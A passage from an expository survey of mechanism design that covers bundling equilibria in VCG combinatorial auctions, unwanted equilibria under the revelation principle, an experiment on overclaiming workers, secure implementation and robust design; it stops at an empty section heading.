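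In a VCG auction of $m$ goods, each buyer must report values for $2^m - 1$ bundles, which is 1,023 for ten goods and more than $10^{15}$ for fifty. Holzman and colleagues asked what happens if the seller accepts bids on every bundle but buyers bid on only some. They assume that each buyer cares only about the goods she receives, that an extra good never makes a bundle worth less, and that the seller sets no reserve prices.

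Let $\Sigma$ be a family of bundles that includes the empty one. A buyer who bids on $\Sigma$ reports her true value for each bundle in the family. For any other bundle $B$, she reports the value of the best family member it contains:

$$v^{\Sigma}(B) = \max_{C \in \Sigma,\; C \subseteq B} v(C)$$

Holzman and colleagues call this a bundling equilibrium if it is an ex post equilibrium in every VCG auction, whatever the number of buyers and however the seller breaks ties.

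Their smallest example has two goods. Buyer 1 wants only a and buyer 2 wants only b, and each would pay up to 1. If both bid truthfully, each gets the good they want and pays 0, because neither deprives the other of anything. The surplus, meaning the total value to the buyers, is 2, and the seller's revenue is 0.

Now suppose both bid only on the pair. Each reports 1 for a and b together and 0 for either good alone, so one of them wins both goods and pays 1. Surplus and revenue are both 1. Buyer 1 can't gain by switching to an honest bid. Buyer 2 has reported 0 for b alone, so if buyer 1 won a, buyer 2's reported value would fall from 1 to 0. Buyer 1 would have to pay that difference of 1 for a good worth 1 to her.

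Bundling can reduce the seller's revenue. Suppose two buyers want a and two want b. If they bid truthfully, they compete for each good, and surplus and revenue are both 2. If all four bid only on the pair, one wins it for 1, and surplus and revenue are both 1.

### Which families work

Holzman and colleagues proved that a family of bundles $\Sigma$ gives a bundling equilibrium if and only if it is a quasi-field. A quasi-field contains the complement of each of its bundles and the union of any two of its disjoint bundles.

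To see why this is enough, suppose every buyer except buyer 1 bids only on bundles in a quasi-field. An honest bid is always a best reply for her, so we only need to check that bidding on the same quasi-field gives her an equal payoff. As in the proof that VCG is truthful, we can do this by comparing the total value of the allocations that result from the two bids, using her true value and the others' reports.

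1. Take the best allocation when buyer 1 is honest. Each other buyer's reported value for his bundle comes from some family member inside it, so he can give up the rest of the bundle without lowering his reported value.
2. The trimmed bundles have no goods in common, so their union is in the family, and so is everything outside that union.
3. Give buyer 1 everything outside the union. She already had some or all of it, so the total does not fall.
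4. Buyer 1 now holds a bundle in the family, and she reports its true value even when she bids only on the family. That report never overstates her value for anything, so the allocation the seller picks must have a true total at least as high as this one.

A family that is not a quasi-field can leave goods unused. With four goods a, b, c and d, let the family contain a, d, bcd, abc, all four goods and the empty bundle. This family is closed under complements, but it does not contain ad, the union of a and d. Suppose buyer 2 wants a, buyer 3 wants d, and buyer 1 wants b and c together, each at a value of 1. Buyer 1 reports 0 for bc, since the empty bundle is the only family member inside it. The seller gives a to buyer 2 and d to buyer 3, and may keep b and c. Buyer 1 would have won b and c for free by bidding honestly. This could not happen with only two buyers, because closure under complements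 is then sufficient for equilibrium.

The easiest way to build a quasi-field is to sort the goods into packages and bid on every combination of packages. For example, sorting four goods into the packages ab and cd gives the family ab, cd, abcd and the empty bundle. Some quasi-fields cannot be built this way, such as the family ab, cd, ac, bd, abcd and the empty bundle.

### How much surplus bundling can lose

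Holzman and colleagues measure the loss by the highest possible ratio of surplus under honest bidding to surplus under bundling. For twelve goods in equal packages, their results give the following figures.

| Packages | Values each buyer reports | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 63 | at most 4 |
| 12 (honest bidding) | 4,095 | 1 |

With a single bundle of $m$ goods, the ratio is $m$. The worst case is $m$ buyers who each want a different good. Honest bidding would serve all of them, but bundling serves only one. With two packages, the ratio is the size of the larger one, because buyers who want different goods from it must compete for the whole package. With three packages, the ratio is the greater of the size of the largest package and half of $m$, rounded down. In the table, the third package does not improve the ratio. The worst case has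 six buyers, two for each pair of packages, who each want one good from both packages in their pair. There are enough goods for all six, but any two buyers need a package in common, so only one can win.

For $k$ packages with at most $\beta$ goods each, the ratio is at most

$$\beta \cdot \max_{j = 1, \dots, k} \min\{j,\; k/j\} \;\le\; \beta\sqrt{k}$$

The proof starts from the best allocation under honest bidding and rounds each buyer's bundle up to whole packages, so some buyers may now need the same package. It then sorts the buyers into as few groups as possible so that no two buyers in a group need the same package. The bundling auction could serve any one group in full, so the ratio is at most the number of groups, $s$. Any two groups must need some package in common, or they could be merged. At most $\beta$ groups can need the same package, since it holds at most $\beta$ goods.

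Let $h$ be the smallest number of packages that any group needs. Each package is needed by at most $\beta$ groups, and every group shares a package with the smallest group, so $s \le h\beta$. Each group needs at least $h$ packages, so $sh \le k\beta$, or $s \le k\beta/h$. Multiplying the two inequalities gives the bound, which is at most $m/\sqrt{k}$ if the packages are of equal size.

The bound is exact in infinitely many cases. In one, 21 goods are divided into seven packages of three. Seven buyers each want one good from each of three packages, chosen so that any two buyers have exactly one package in common and three buyers need each package. Honest bidding serves all seven buyers, while bundling serves one. Equal packages are not always best, since packages of 2, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3 goods lower the worst case from 7 to 6.

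Quasi-fields that do not come from packages can do a little better. If an even number of goods is split into two halves, the family of all bundles with equally many goods from each half has a worst-case ratio of 2. For twenty goods this family has 184,756 bundles, whereas any set of packages that does as well needs at least 262,144. But every quasi-field still needs many bundles to guarantee a low ratio. When each of $m$ buyers wants a different good, a family with a ratio of at most $m/k$ must be able to serve $k$ of them at once, so it contains $k$ disjoint bundles and therefore all $2^k$ of their unions. Guaranteeing half the surplus from fifty goods would thus require at least 33 million bundles.

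### Are there any others?

*Characterization of ex post equilibrium in the VCG combinatorial auctions* (Holzman and Monderer, 2004) proves that with at least three potential buyers, every ex post equilibrium of these auctions is a bundling equilibrium in which all buyers use the same family of bundles. With a single good, the only quasi-field consists of the good and the empty bundle, so the theorem allows only honest bidding. Yet in the three-bidder auction, it is an ex post equilibrium for bidder 1 to bid 10 and the others to bid 0, which is neither honest nor symmetric.

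The two results define equilibrium differently. Holzman and Monderer require the strategies to remain an ex post equilibrium when any of the buyers are absent. As Blume and colleagues point out, the lopsided equilibria do not meet this condition. If bidder 1 stays away, bidders 2 and 3 both bid 0 for a painting they want, and each would gain by bidding more. The condition makes sense if buyers do not know who else will take part. If everyone knows that bidder 1 will, the threshold equilibrium remains an equilibrium when any other bidder joins or leaves.

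Another difference is that Blume and Heidhues assume a highest possible value, while Holzman and Monderer do not. Without that limit, a bid of 10 would not deter a rival with a value of 12. This rules out the equilibrium in which bidder 1 always bids 10, but not the threshold equilibria, in which bidders with high values bid truthfully.

The theorem also fails without a third buyer. Suppose two buyers bid for goods a and b. Buyer 1 reports her true values for a and for the pair but 0 for b, and buyer 2 reports his true values for b and for the pair but 0 for a. These strategies form an ex post equilibrium that is not symmetric. Whenever buyer 2's bid leaves something for buyer 1, it leaves a or the pair, because he bids 0 for a, and she has reported her true values for both.

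This no longer works with a third buyer, whichever goods he bids on. If he bids only on a, he may win it, leaving buyer 1 with nothing because she didn't bid on b, which she could have won for free. If he bids only on b, the same can happen to buyer 2. If he bids only on the pair, he can miss out on b when buyer 1 wins a.

Reserve prices can also eliminate these equilibria. Holzman and colleagues show that if the seller sets a positive reserve price on each good, honest bidding is the only bundling equilibrium left. For example, suppose each good has a reserve price of 0.20 and a single buyer wants only a, which is worth 1 to her. If she bids on the pair, she pays 0.40, but an honest bid gets her a for 0.20. A reserve price only on the whole set of goods leaves all the bundling equilibria in place.

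### Decisions other than auctions

*Ex-post equilibrium and VCG mechanisms* (Rozen and Smorodinsky, 2014) extended the idea to any decision among many alternatives. Suppose ten people need the same workshop and must agree on the order in which they use it. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, and under VCG each person must report a value for every one.

Rozen and Smorodinsky keep the requirement that an equilibrium should survive the absence of any participants, and let people value the alternatives in any way. They prove that with at least three participants, or with two participants and at least three alternatives, everyone must report their true values, except that each person may add a constant to all of their values. Such a constant doesn't affect the decision.

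A shortcut is available if each person's favourite alternative is known in advance and does not depend on their type, as in an auction, where every buyer would most like to receive everything, or in the workshop, where everyone would most like to go first. Participants can then agree on a list that includes a favourite for each of them, report their true values for the alternatives on the list and report 0 for the rest. If values are never negative, this is an ex post equilibrium. Everyone else reports 0 for an alternative off the list, so if a participant gets one chosen, only her own value counts towards the total, and her favourite is worth at least as much to her. In the workshop, a list of ten orders is enough for the ten people, with one order starting with each person.

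The list does not need to be closed under any operation, whereas a family of bundles in an auction does. In Rozen and Smorodinsky's general model, everyone reports 0 for an alternative off the list, but in an auction a bid for a bundle counts in every allocation that gives the buyer that bundle. In the example with four goods, buyer 2's bid for a counted towards the allocation that gave bc to buyer 1, although buyer 1 had reported nothing for bc. With buyer 2's bid counted, an honest bid from buyer 1 was enough to bring about that allocation.

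Participants can lose a lot even if the list is nearly complete. Suppose three people value their own favourites at 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 and other people's favourites at 0, and each values a compromise at 1. If only the compromise is missing from the list, the third person's favourite wins, with a total value of 1.3 instead of 3. In general, the worst-case ratio of the best possible total value to the total achieved is the number of participants. It is lower if no alternative ever has a positive value for more than a few people, or if all values lie in a narrow positive range. For values between 2 and 3, for instance, the ratio cannot exceed 1.5.

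### The same auction, several truthful mechanisms

Copying each of these equilibria gives a different truthful direct mechanism.

| Equilibrium | Truthful direct mechanism with the same outcomes |
|---|---|
| Second-price auction, honest bids | The second-price auction itself |
| Second-price auction, bidder 1 bids 10 and the others 0 | Give the painting to bidder 1 free |
| VCG for two goods, bids only on the pair | A second-price auction of the pair |
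| VCG, bids only on the family $\Sigma$ | VCG that sells only bundles in $\Sigma$ |

Even if a seller knows that honesty is dominant in her auction and that the bidders are in an ex post equilibrium, she does not know who will win or what they will pay. To infer the honest outcome, she must also know that the allocation is the honest one. The uniqueness of payments then implies that the bidders pay what they would pay if they were honest.

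Tennenholtz (2007), in *Ex-Post Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions*, argues that researchers should study all the ex post equilibria of a mechanism, even when it has a dominant strategy. The strong revelation principle had given economists a reason to ignore the other equilibria, because a direct mechanism can replace each one, but that mechanism may require exponentially more communication. In a VCG auction of fifty goods, bidders can't follow the dominant strategy because they would have to report values for about $10^{15}$ bundles. Bidding on only a few bundles is feasible and can still be an ex post equilibrium.

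Tennenholtz distinguishes this from the usual models of limited reasoning. When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated a known number of times, for instance, cooperation can be an equilibrium among players with limited computing power, but not among players with unlimited power. The bundling equilibria exist whether or not buyers have such limits. The limits only help determine which equilibrium buyers play.

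These equilibria require buyers to settle on the same family of packages. Suppose four goods, a, b, c and d, are for sale. Buyer 1 wants only a and buyer 2 wants only d, and each values that good at 1. If both use the packages ab and cd, or both use ac and bd, each gets the good they want and pays nothing. But if buyer 1 uses ab and cd while buyer 2 uses ac and bd, buyer 1 bids for ab and buyer 2 bids for bd. They then compete for b, which neither wants, and the winner pays 1. Truthful bidding avoids this risk because it is a dominant strategy.

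Buyers may also disagree about which family of packages is best. Suppose buyer 1 values a at 3, buyer 2 values b and c together at 2, and buyer 3 values b at 1. If everyone uses the packages a and bc, buyer 2 wins bc for 1 and buyer 3 gets nothing. If everyone uses b and ac, buyer 3 wins b for free and buyer 2 gets nothing. Buyer 2 therefore prefers the first family and buyer 3 prefers the second.

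Holzman and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell in advance which equilibrium the buyers will reach. They suggest that buyers may learn one over time, or that the organizer could recommend a family of bundles. Each buyer may ignore the recommendation but has no reason to if the others follow it. However, an organizer who knows which family she wants can refuse bids on any other bundle. Bidding truthfully on the family is then a dominant strategy, buyers need not coordinate, and the family need not be a quasi-field. Holzman and colleagues reply that an organizer who runs many auctions for different kinds of users may not want to keep changing the rules.

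The case for bundling also depends on buyers having complicated values. A buyer who wants only item a can bid honestly in a few words, by saying that any bundle containing a is worth 1 to her. Holzman and colleagues don't consider such short bids and only count the bundles in the family.

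## Unwanted equilibria and what the revelation principle assumes about them

The revelation principle reproduces one equilibrium of the original mechanism as truthful reporting in a new direct mechanism. The new mechanism may still have other equilibria, such as the bundling equilibria of VCG auctions.

Partial implementation requires only that *some* equilibrium produce the outcomes a rule prescribes, while full implementation requires that *every* equilibrium do so. The revelation principle concerns only partial implementation.

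Dasgupta and colleagues showed in 1979 that even when honesty is a dominant strategy in a rule's direct mechanism, there may be no mechanism that fully implements the rule in dominant strategies. The problem arises when a participant has two dominant strategies that are equally good for her but not for other people or the designer.

### Two workers who both claim to be experts

Rafael Repullo published an example of this in 1985, as an abstract table of outcomes. Brown, Park and Velez (2026) turned it into a hiring problem in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*. A principal has a delicate task and a perfunctory one to assign to two workers. Each worker is either an expert or a beginner, and only the worker knows which. The principal wants to pay experts a high salary and beginners a low one. If only one worker is an expert, he should do the delicate task, and if both have the same skill, they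 should split the two tasks evenly. She asks each worker for his type and applies this rule to their answers.

| Worker's report | Colleague's report | Worker's contract | Worth to an expert | Worth to a beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | High salary, half of each task | 4 | 4 |
| Beginner | Expert | Low salary, perfunctory task | 0 | 4 |
| Expert | Beginner | High salary, delicate task | 2 | 2 |
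| Beginner | Beginner | Low salary, half of each task | 1 | 2 |

An expert always does better by telling the truth. A beginner gets 4 if his colleague reports "expert" and 2 if his colleague reports "beginner", whatever he reports himself, because the higher salary for reporting "expert" exactly makes up for the extra delicate work. Honesty is therefore dominant for both types, but claiming to be an expert is also dominant for a beginner.

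A beginner's report does affect his colleague's payoff. Two beginners get 2 each if both are honest and 4 each if both overclaim. When a beginner works with an expert, the beginner gets 4 either way, but the expert gets 2 if the beginner is honest and 4 if he overclaims. Neither worker is ever worse off when beginners overclaim, and at least one gains unless both are experts. The workers don't need to trust each other either, since a beginner loses nothing by overclaiming if his colleague is honest. The principal then pays high salaries to beginners.

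### Why another mechanism does not help

Brown and colleagues prove that a different procedure, perhaps with interviews or several rounds of questions, cannot solve the principal's problem if she relies on ex post equilibrium. Any mechanism that implements her rule in an ex post equilibrium also has an ex post equilibrium that gives the workers' preferred outcomes. They credit the result to Repullo, who proved essentially the same thing for dominant strategies.

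Let $f$ be the principal's rule, and let $s$ be an ex post equilibrium of some mechanism that produces $f$. Suppose the direct mechanism for $f$ has another ex post equilibrium, in which a participant of type $t_i$ reports $r_i$. The claim is that the original mechanism then also has an ex post equilibrium in which each participant plays $s_i(r_i)$. In the example, $r_i$ is always "expert", so beginners act as experts do under $s$.

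To prove this, take a participant $i$ of type $t_i$ whose colleagues play $s_{-i}(r_{-i})$, and compare $s_i(r_i)$ with any other line of play $x_i$. Honest play, $s_i(t_i)$, lies between the two:

$$u_i(t_i;\, s_i(r_i),\, s_{-i}(r_{-i})) \;\ge\; u_i(t_i;\, s_i(t_i),\, s_{-i}(r_{-i})) \;\ge\; u_i(t_i;\, x_i,\, s_{-i}(r_{-i}))$$

The left inequality compares the direct mechanism's outcomes $f(r_i, r_{-i})$ and $f(t_i, r_{-i})$, and it holds because reporting $r_i$ is part of an equilibrium there. The right inequality holds because $s$ is an ex post equilibrium, so $s_i(t_i)$ is a best reply when the others have types $r_{-i}$ and follow $s$. Their true types may differ from $r_{-i}$, but with private values, $i$ cares only about how they play.

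The same argument applies to the lopsided equilibrium of the sealed second-price auction, in which bidder 1 bids 10 and everyone else bids 0. A rising clock auction with the same outcomes under truthful bidding must have a matching equilibrium, in which bidder 1 is prepared to stay until the price reaches 10 and the others leave at once. A reserve price removes such equilibria only because it changes the rule the seller is implementing.

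With private values, moving to a direct mechanism cannot add an unwanted ex post outcome that the original lacked. An indirect mechanism can still change whether the strategies behind an unwanted outcome are dominant. Brown and colleagues do this by letting workers leave the question blank. If one worker does so, the principal assumes he is the opposite of what his colleague reports. If both do, she treats both as beginners. Against a colleague who leaves the question blank, a beginner gets 4 if he is honest and 2 if he claims to be an expert. Honesty is now the only dominant strategy. But the equilibrium in which everybody claims to be an expert survives, because nobody in it leaves the question blank.

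### Making the misreport a lie

Since the theory gives the principal no way to rule out the unwanted equilibrium, Brown and colleagues tested whether people's dislike of lying would help. They ran 14 sessions with 159 subjects at Texas A&M University in April and May 2021. Two-thirds were workers, who earned the payoffs in the table above in dollars. The rest were "staffers", who stood in for the principal and made no decisions. A staffer earned $5 if the mechanism identified both workers' types correctly, $3 if it identified one, and $1 if it identified neither. A false report therefore reduced the staffer's earnings, although the three people's total earnings were the same in both equilibria.

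Each session had three practice periods and ten that could count for payment. In every period, the computer drew new types with equal probability and formed new groups. Workers could see the payoffs of everyone in the group for each combination of types. In the explicit versions of the experiment, workers typed a statement such as "I am an expert", while in the neutral versions they typed "Option A" or "Option B". Half of the versions also had the blank option.

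In the neutral version without a blank option, the overclaiming pair occurred in 60.8 percent of cases. Both workers reported their true types in only 28.3 percent of cases, and in nearly all of those, both were experts. The table compares the other versions with this baseline.

| Messages | Blank option | Change in overclaiming pairs | Change in honest pairs | Beginners who reported honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
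| Neutral | No | Baseline | Baseline | 20.2% |
| Explicit | No | −39 points | +36 points | 65.2% |
| Neutral | Yes | −11 points | +8 points | 26.5% |
| Explicit | Yes | −38 points | +28 points | 51.1% |

Without the blank option, describing the misreport as a lie raised the staffer's average earnings by $0.90 from a baseline of $3.27 and lowered the two workers' combined earnings by $1.01 from $7.52. Removing the dominance of overclaiming did not have a statistically significant effect.

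This does not show that people ignore dominance. Workers left the question blank only 2.7 percent of the time in the neutral version and 4.6 percent in the explicit one, so overclaiming cost a beginner about 5 or 9 cents on average, respectively, while two beginners could gain $2 each by overclaiming together. Brown and colleagues point out that playing a weakly dominated strategy can be rational in these circumstances.

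The design also cannot show exactly why the explicit wording worked. Typing "I am an expert" makes a beginner's report a lie, but the labels also make honesty an obvious way for two strangers to coordinate. Subjects might have followed the labels without any distaste for lying. The experiment also does not cover lies that pay the liar directly. A beginner gained from lying only if his colleague also claimed to be an expert, and in that case he would have gained just as much by being honest. Someone who could cut their own tax bill with a false report would have a stronger temptation to lie, and probably more money at stake than the $13.61 that subjects earned on average.

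### Assuming the best equilibrium

A designer who accepts Bayesian equilibrium has more options, because extra messages can sometimes remove an unwanted equilibrium. But she may then do worse if she uses only direct mechanisms. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, works out when she can be sure that this restriction will not hurt her.

Whitmeyer supposes that the designer reduces the set of payoffs she might get in a mechanism's equilibria to one number. She may use any rule that varies continuously with the set and gives a number between the worst payoff and the best, such as the worst, the best, or the average of the two. Whitmeyer proves that truthful direct mechanisms are as good as all others in every finite environment if and only if the designer uses the best payoff. The "if" part is the ordinary revelation principle, and his contribution is the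 "only if". The result holds even if one considers only environments with private values and independent types.

The proof builds an environment where any other attitude fails. Suppose there are two participants, each equally likely to be of type 0 or type 1. The direct mechanism asks for their types, and the outcome is the pair of reports. Each participant gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. The designer gets 10 if both tell the truth, 4 if both lie and 1 if only one lies.

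Honesty is an equilibrium, and so is lying. In other equilibria, each participant lies half the time, which gives the designer an expected payoff of $\frac{1}{4} \cdot 10 + \frac{1}{4} \cdot 4 + \frac{1}{2} \cdot 1 = 4$. Her possible equilibrium payoffs are therefore 10 and 4.

Now she adds a third message, C, with its own outcomes. The table gives a participant's payoff from each choice.

| Participant's choice | Other tells the truth | Other lies | Other says C |
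|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Say C | −½ | 1 | −½ |

Saying C is better than lying whatever the other participant does, so nobody lies. Once lying is ruled out, telling the truth is better than saying C. Telling the truth is therefore the only equilibrium, and the designer gets 10 for certain.

No direct mechanism can do this. To get 10 every time, the designer needs a different outcome for each of the four combinations of types. Each participant has only two possible reports, so these outcomes use all four combinations of reports and leave none for the outcomes that involve C. The mechanism must therefore be the original one, perhaps with the labels swapped, and so it also has the lying equilibrium. Whitmeyer shows that direct mechanisms that come close to 10 also have an equilibrium with a payoff close to 4. A designer who averages the best and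 worst equilibrium payoffs would value the original mechanism at 7 and the one with the extra message at 10. She would value them equally only if she assumed that participants would play her preferred equilibrium.

In this version, participants care whether the other has lied, so their payoffs depend on both types. To get private values, Whitmeyer makes type 0 much more likely than type 1 and lets each participant's payoff depend on the other's report rather than the other's type. A report of 1 is then usually a lie, and participants still want to match each other.

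Whitmeyer's example does not conflict with Repullo's result that no other mechanism can remove an unwanted ex post equilibrium. That result needs both private values and ex post equilibrium, and each version of the example lacks one of them. In the first version, values are not private. In the second, honesty is best only on average, because a participant who knew that the other's true type was 1 would rather lie.

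Whitmeyer's second theorem covers a case where the participants know how likely the types are but the designer does not. Suppose participant 2 is of type 0 with probability 80 or 20 percent. Participant 1 and the designer both get 10 if the outcome matches participant 2's type and 0 otherwise, while participant 2 always prefers outcome 0. If participant 1 chooses the outcome, he picks the likelier type, and the designer expects 8 under either probability. In a direct mechanism, participant 1 has no type to report, and participant 2's reports don't help the designer because both of her types want the same outcome. If the designer fixes the outcome, she expects 8 under one probability and 2 under the other. The direct mechanism appears to do as well only if the designer assumes both the favourable probability and the favourable equilibrium.

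### Removing equilibria with payments

Whitmeyer also shows how to avoid assuming that participants play the equilibrium the designer prefers. Suppose that values are private, types are independent and the designer can set any payments. Then, for any equilibrium of any mechanism that participants are willing to join, the designer can find a direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is the only Bayesian equilibrium and her expected payoff is as close as she likes to her payoff in the original equilibrium.

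The method adds a side bet to the payments. With two participants who are each equally likely to be of type 0 or 1, participant 1 wins the bet if their reports match, and participant 2 wins if they differ. If participant 2 is honest, his report is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the bet is worth nothing on average to participant 1 whatever she reports. The same is true for participant 2 if participant 1 is honest, so honesty remains an equilibrium.

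If the stakes are high enough, the bet rules out every other equilibrium. A participant who reported one type noticeably more than half the time would lose money to the other participant, so in equilibrium each of them reports each type about half the time. Participant 1 then faces about the same mix of reports as if participant 2 were honest, and with private values nothing else about him matters to her. Honesty is strictly best against honest reports, so she tells the truth, and so does he. With more types, Whitmeyer pairs up the participants' reports and adds a bet for each pair.

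The bets work only if participants don't mind risk and can pay large sums, and the designer knows the probability of each type. Truthful reporting is also no longer an ex post equilibrium, because the loser of a bet will wish she had reported something else.

This argument requires honesty to be strictly best, but the original equilibrium may have ties. Whitmeyer breaks them by switching, with a small probability, to a mechanism in which every lie leaves the liar worse off, which is why the designer only comes close to the original payoff. In a mechanism where honesty is already dominant, breaking the ties is enough, and no bets are necessary. For example, one time in a hundred, the seller of the painting could ignore the auction, pick one of the three bidders at random, draw a price between 0 and 10, and sell at that price if the bidder's bid is at least that high. Honest bidding is then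 strictly better than any other bid, so it is the only equilibrium.

Still, if bidder 1 bids 10 for a painting worth 2 to her, she loses only about 0.01 on average. In the experiment with the two workers, an expected loss of 5 cents did little to discourage overclaiming.

### Secure implementation

Repullo responded to unwanted equilibria by replacing dominant strategies with Nash or Bayesian equilibrium as the standard for implementation. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, object that people without a dominant strategy have to guess what others will do, and may guess wrong. They require that participants have dominant strategies that produce the outcome the rule prescribes, and that every Nash equilibrium also produce it, for every combination of types. These are equilibria among people who know each other's types, so the requirement covers every ex post equilibrium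 and many others.

For this standard too, the designer need only consider direct mechanisms. Let $f(r)$ be the outcome, including payments, when participants report $r$, and write $u_i(t_i, f(r))$ for what it is worth to $i$. If honesty is dominant, false reports $r$ form a Nash equilibrium exactly when everyone would do equally well by switching to the truth:

$$u_i(t_i, f(r_i, r_{-i})) = u_i(t_i, f(t_i, r_{-i})) \quad \text{for every } i$$

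Unwanted equilibria are therefore combinations of lies in which nobody is worse off for lying, given the other lies. The rectangular property of Saijo and colleagues requires $f(r)$ to be the same as $f(t)$ whenever these equations hold. They prove that a rule is securely implementable if and only if it has this property and honesty is dominant. For such a rule, every Bayesian equilibrium of the direct mechanism gives the right outcome with certainty, whatever the participants believe.

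The second-price auction has an unwanted equilibrium. If two bidders value a painting at 10 and 7 but bid 0 and 12, the first loses whether she bids 0 or 10, and the second wins and pays nothing whether he bids 12 or 7. The painting goes to the bidder who values it less, and neither bidder would gain by bidding truthfully instead.

Yes-or-no decisions fail in the same way. Suppose two neighbours would each gain 5 from a project, but each reports a loss of 6. If one switches to the truth, the reported total is −1, so the project still does not go ahead. Saijo and colleagues prove that when participants' gains and losses can be any number, no payment rule makes the best yes-or-no decision securely implementable.

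Unwanted equilibria are easier to rule out when the decision can vary continuously. Suppose two flatmates would like the thermostat at 18 and 22 degrees, and each one's discomfort is the square of the distance from their favourite temperature. The landlord sets the average of the two reports and charges each flatmate the discomfort implied by the other's report. If both are honest, the thermostat is at 20, and each has a discomfort of 4 and a charge of 4. If the first reports 16, the setting falls to 19. Her discomfort drops to 1, but her charge rises to 9, so she is worse off by 2. In general, a flatmate whose report is wrong by $d$ degrees is worse off by $d^2/2$, whatever the other reports, so honesty is the only equilibrium.

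Dividing a cake with suitable payments can also be secure, as long as it is never best to give one person the whole cake. If that is sometimes best, there may be equilibria in which one person exaggerates how much they want the cake and gets all of it, while the others understate how much they want it.

Payments are essential here. Suppose three flatmates choose the median of their votes, without payments. If they all want 22 but vote for 18, no single vote can change the result, so this is an equilibrium. Saijo and colleagues prove that, for choices of this kind without payments, a securely implementable rule must be a dictatorship if it never picks an option when everybody prefers another.

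### Does security change what people do?

*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2006) compared two mechanisms in which truth-telling is a dominant strategy, only one of which is secure. *セキュア遂行* (Saijo and Yamato, 2007), a Japanese summary by two of the experimenters, reports the details. Each mechanism had one session of 20 subjects in Tokyo and another at Purdue University, which gave 180 pairs of decisions.

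The insecure mechanism was VCG for a public project worth −6 to one subject and 8 to the other. The secure one worked like the thermostat, with favourite levels of 12 and 17. Subjects never saw the rules. Each received a table of their own payoffs and chose a number from 1 to 25, meeting a different opponent each round. Saijo and Yamato describe this as the easiest setting for a mechanism to work in, so failure here would suggest that the mechanism also fails in harder settings, while success would be weaker evidence that it works there.

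| | VCG project | Secure mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which both played a dominant strategy | 90 of 180 | 146 of 180 |
| Other pairs in a Nash equilibrium with the right decision | 60 | None possible |
| Pairs in a Nash equilibrium with the wrong decision | 1 | None possible |

People thus played dominant strategies much more often in the secure mechanism. But unwanted equilibria do not seem to have caused the failures in the other mechanism. The project should always have gone ahead, and in 29 of the 30 pairs where it did not, the subjects were not in any equilibrium. Subjects may instead have had less reason to be careful. Many false reports in the VCG table did not lower a subject's payoff, whereas in the secure mechanism, any choice more than one step from the best one was strictly worse. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because unwanted equilibria exist only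 where false reports do not lower payoffs.

The subjects also had little chance of finding the unwanted equilibria. In a typical one, the subject who disliked the project earned 294 points instead of 210, but the other earned 182 instead of 210. The subjects had opposed interests and did not know that there were two types, whereas the two workers in the Texas experiment had a common interest in overclaiming and could see each other's payoffs.

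Hagiwara (2019) takes up this last point in *Double Implementation in Dominant Strategy Equilibria and Ex Post Equilibria*. Secure implementation uses a version of Nash equilibrium in which people know each other's preferences, but these subjects knew only their own. He therefore requires only that honesty be a dominant strategy and that every ex post equilibrium give the right outcome, even if other Nash equilibria do not.

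Even with private values, a mechanism with only one dominant-strategy equilibrium can have other ex post equilibria with different outcomes. In Hagiwara's example, two people with two possible types each choose among four alternatives, one of which is always among both people's favourites. Honesty is the only dominant-strategy equilibrium, and it selects that alternative for just one of the four combinations of types. But if each person makes a certain fixed report whatever their type, they get that alternative every time, and neither regrets their report.

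## Doing without assumptions about beliefs, and what it costs

Whitmeyer's side bets remove unwanted equilibria only if the designer knows how likely each type is and the participants agree with her. Many Bayesian mechanisms need this kind of knowledge, but the usual argument for ex post equilibrium is that a designer seldom knows what participants believe about one another. Her rule should therefore work whatever they believe, and according to this argument, any rule that does so must make honest reporting an ex post equilibrium.

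### Making money from beliefs

An example from Chung and Ely (2004), in *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, shows what a seller could gain by relying on beliefs. A painting is worth 4 or 9 to bidder 1 and 5 or 11 to bidder 2, with these probabilities:

| | Bidder 1's value is 4 | Bidder 1's value is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 2's value is 11 | 30% | 10% |
| Bidder 2's value is 5 | 30% | 30% |

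The best auction in which honesty is dominant offers the painting to bidder 2 for 11 and, if he declines, to bidder 1 for 9. It earns $0.4 \times 11 + 0.3 \times 9 = 7.10$ on average. The painting stays unsold when the values are 4 and 5. The seller could sell it to bidder 2 for 5 in that case, but bidder 2 would then also report 5 when his value is 11.

If the bidders' beliefs match the table, the seller can stop bidder 2 from lying with a bet of the kind Cremer and McLean devised. With a value of 5, bidder 2 thinks bidder 1 is equally likely to have either value. With a value of 11, he thinks 4 is three times as likely as 9. So the seller announces that if bidder 2 reports 5, he will get the painting and pay 14 when bidder 1's value is 4, and will receive 9 in cash when it is 9. If bidder 2's value is 5, he is equally likely to lose 9 or gain 9, so he breaks even on average. If his value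 is 11, reporting 5 would lose him 3 with probability 3/4 and gain him 9 with probability 1/4, which also averages zero. He has no reason to lie, and the seller earns 8.60 on average, the whole value of the painting to whichever bidder values it more.

Now suppose the beliefs are slightly different. If bidder 2 has a value of 5 and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that bidder 1's value is 4, he expects to lose 1.80 and stays away. If he has a value of 11 and thinks 4 and 9 are equally likely, he expects to gain 3 by reporting 5. When bidder 2 holds these beliefs at these two values, the seller earns only 6.90, less than from the simple price offers.

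Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, trace the worry about such schemes to Robert Wilson, who in 1987 criticised game theorists for treating one person's estimate of another's preferences as common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. They also cite Zvika Neeman's finding that a seller can't extract the full value in this way unless each bidder's beliefs reveal his value. If a bidder with a value of 5 and another with a value of 11 held the same beliefs, the seller couldn't use a bet to tell them apart.

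### From all beliefs to ex post equilibrium

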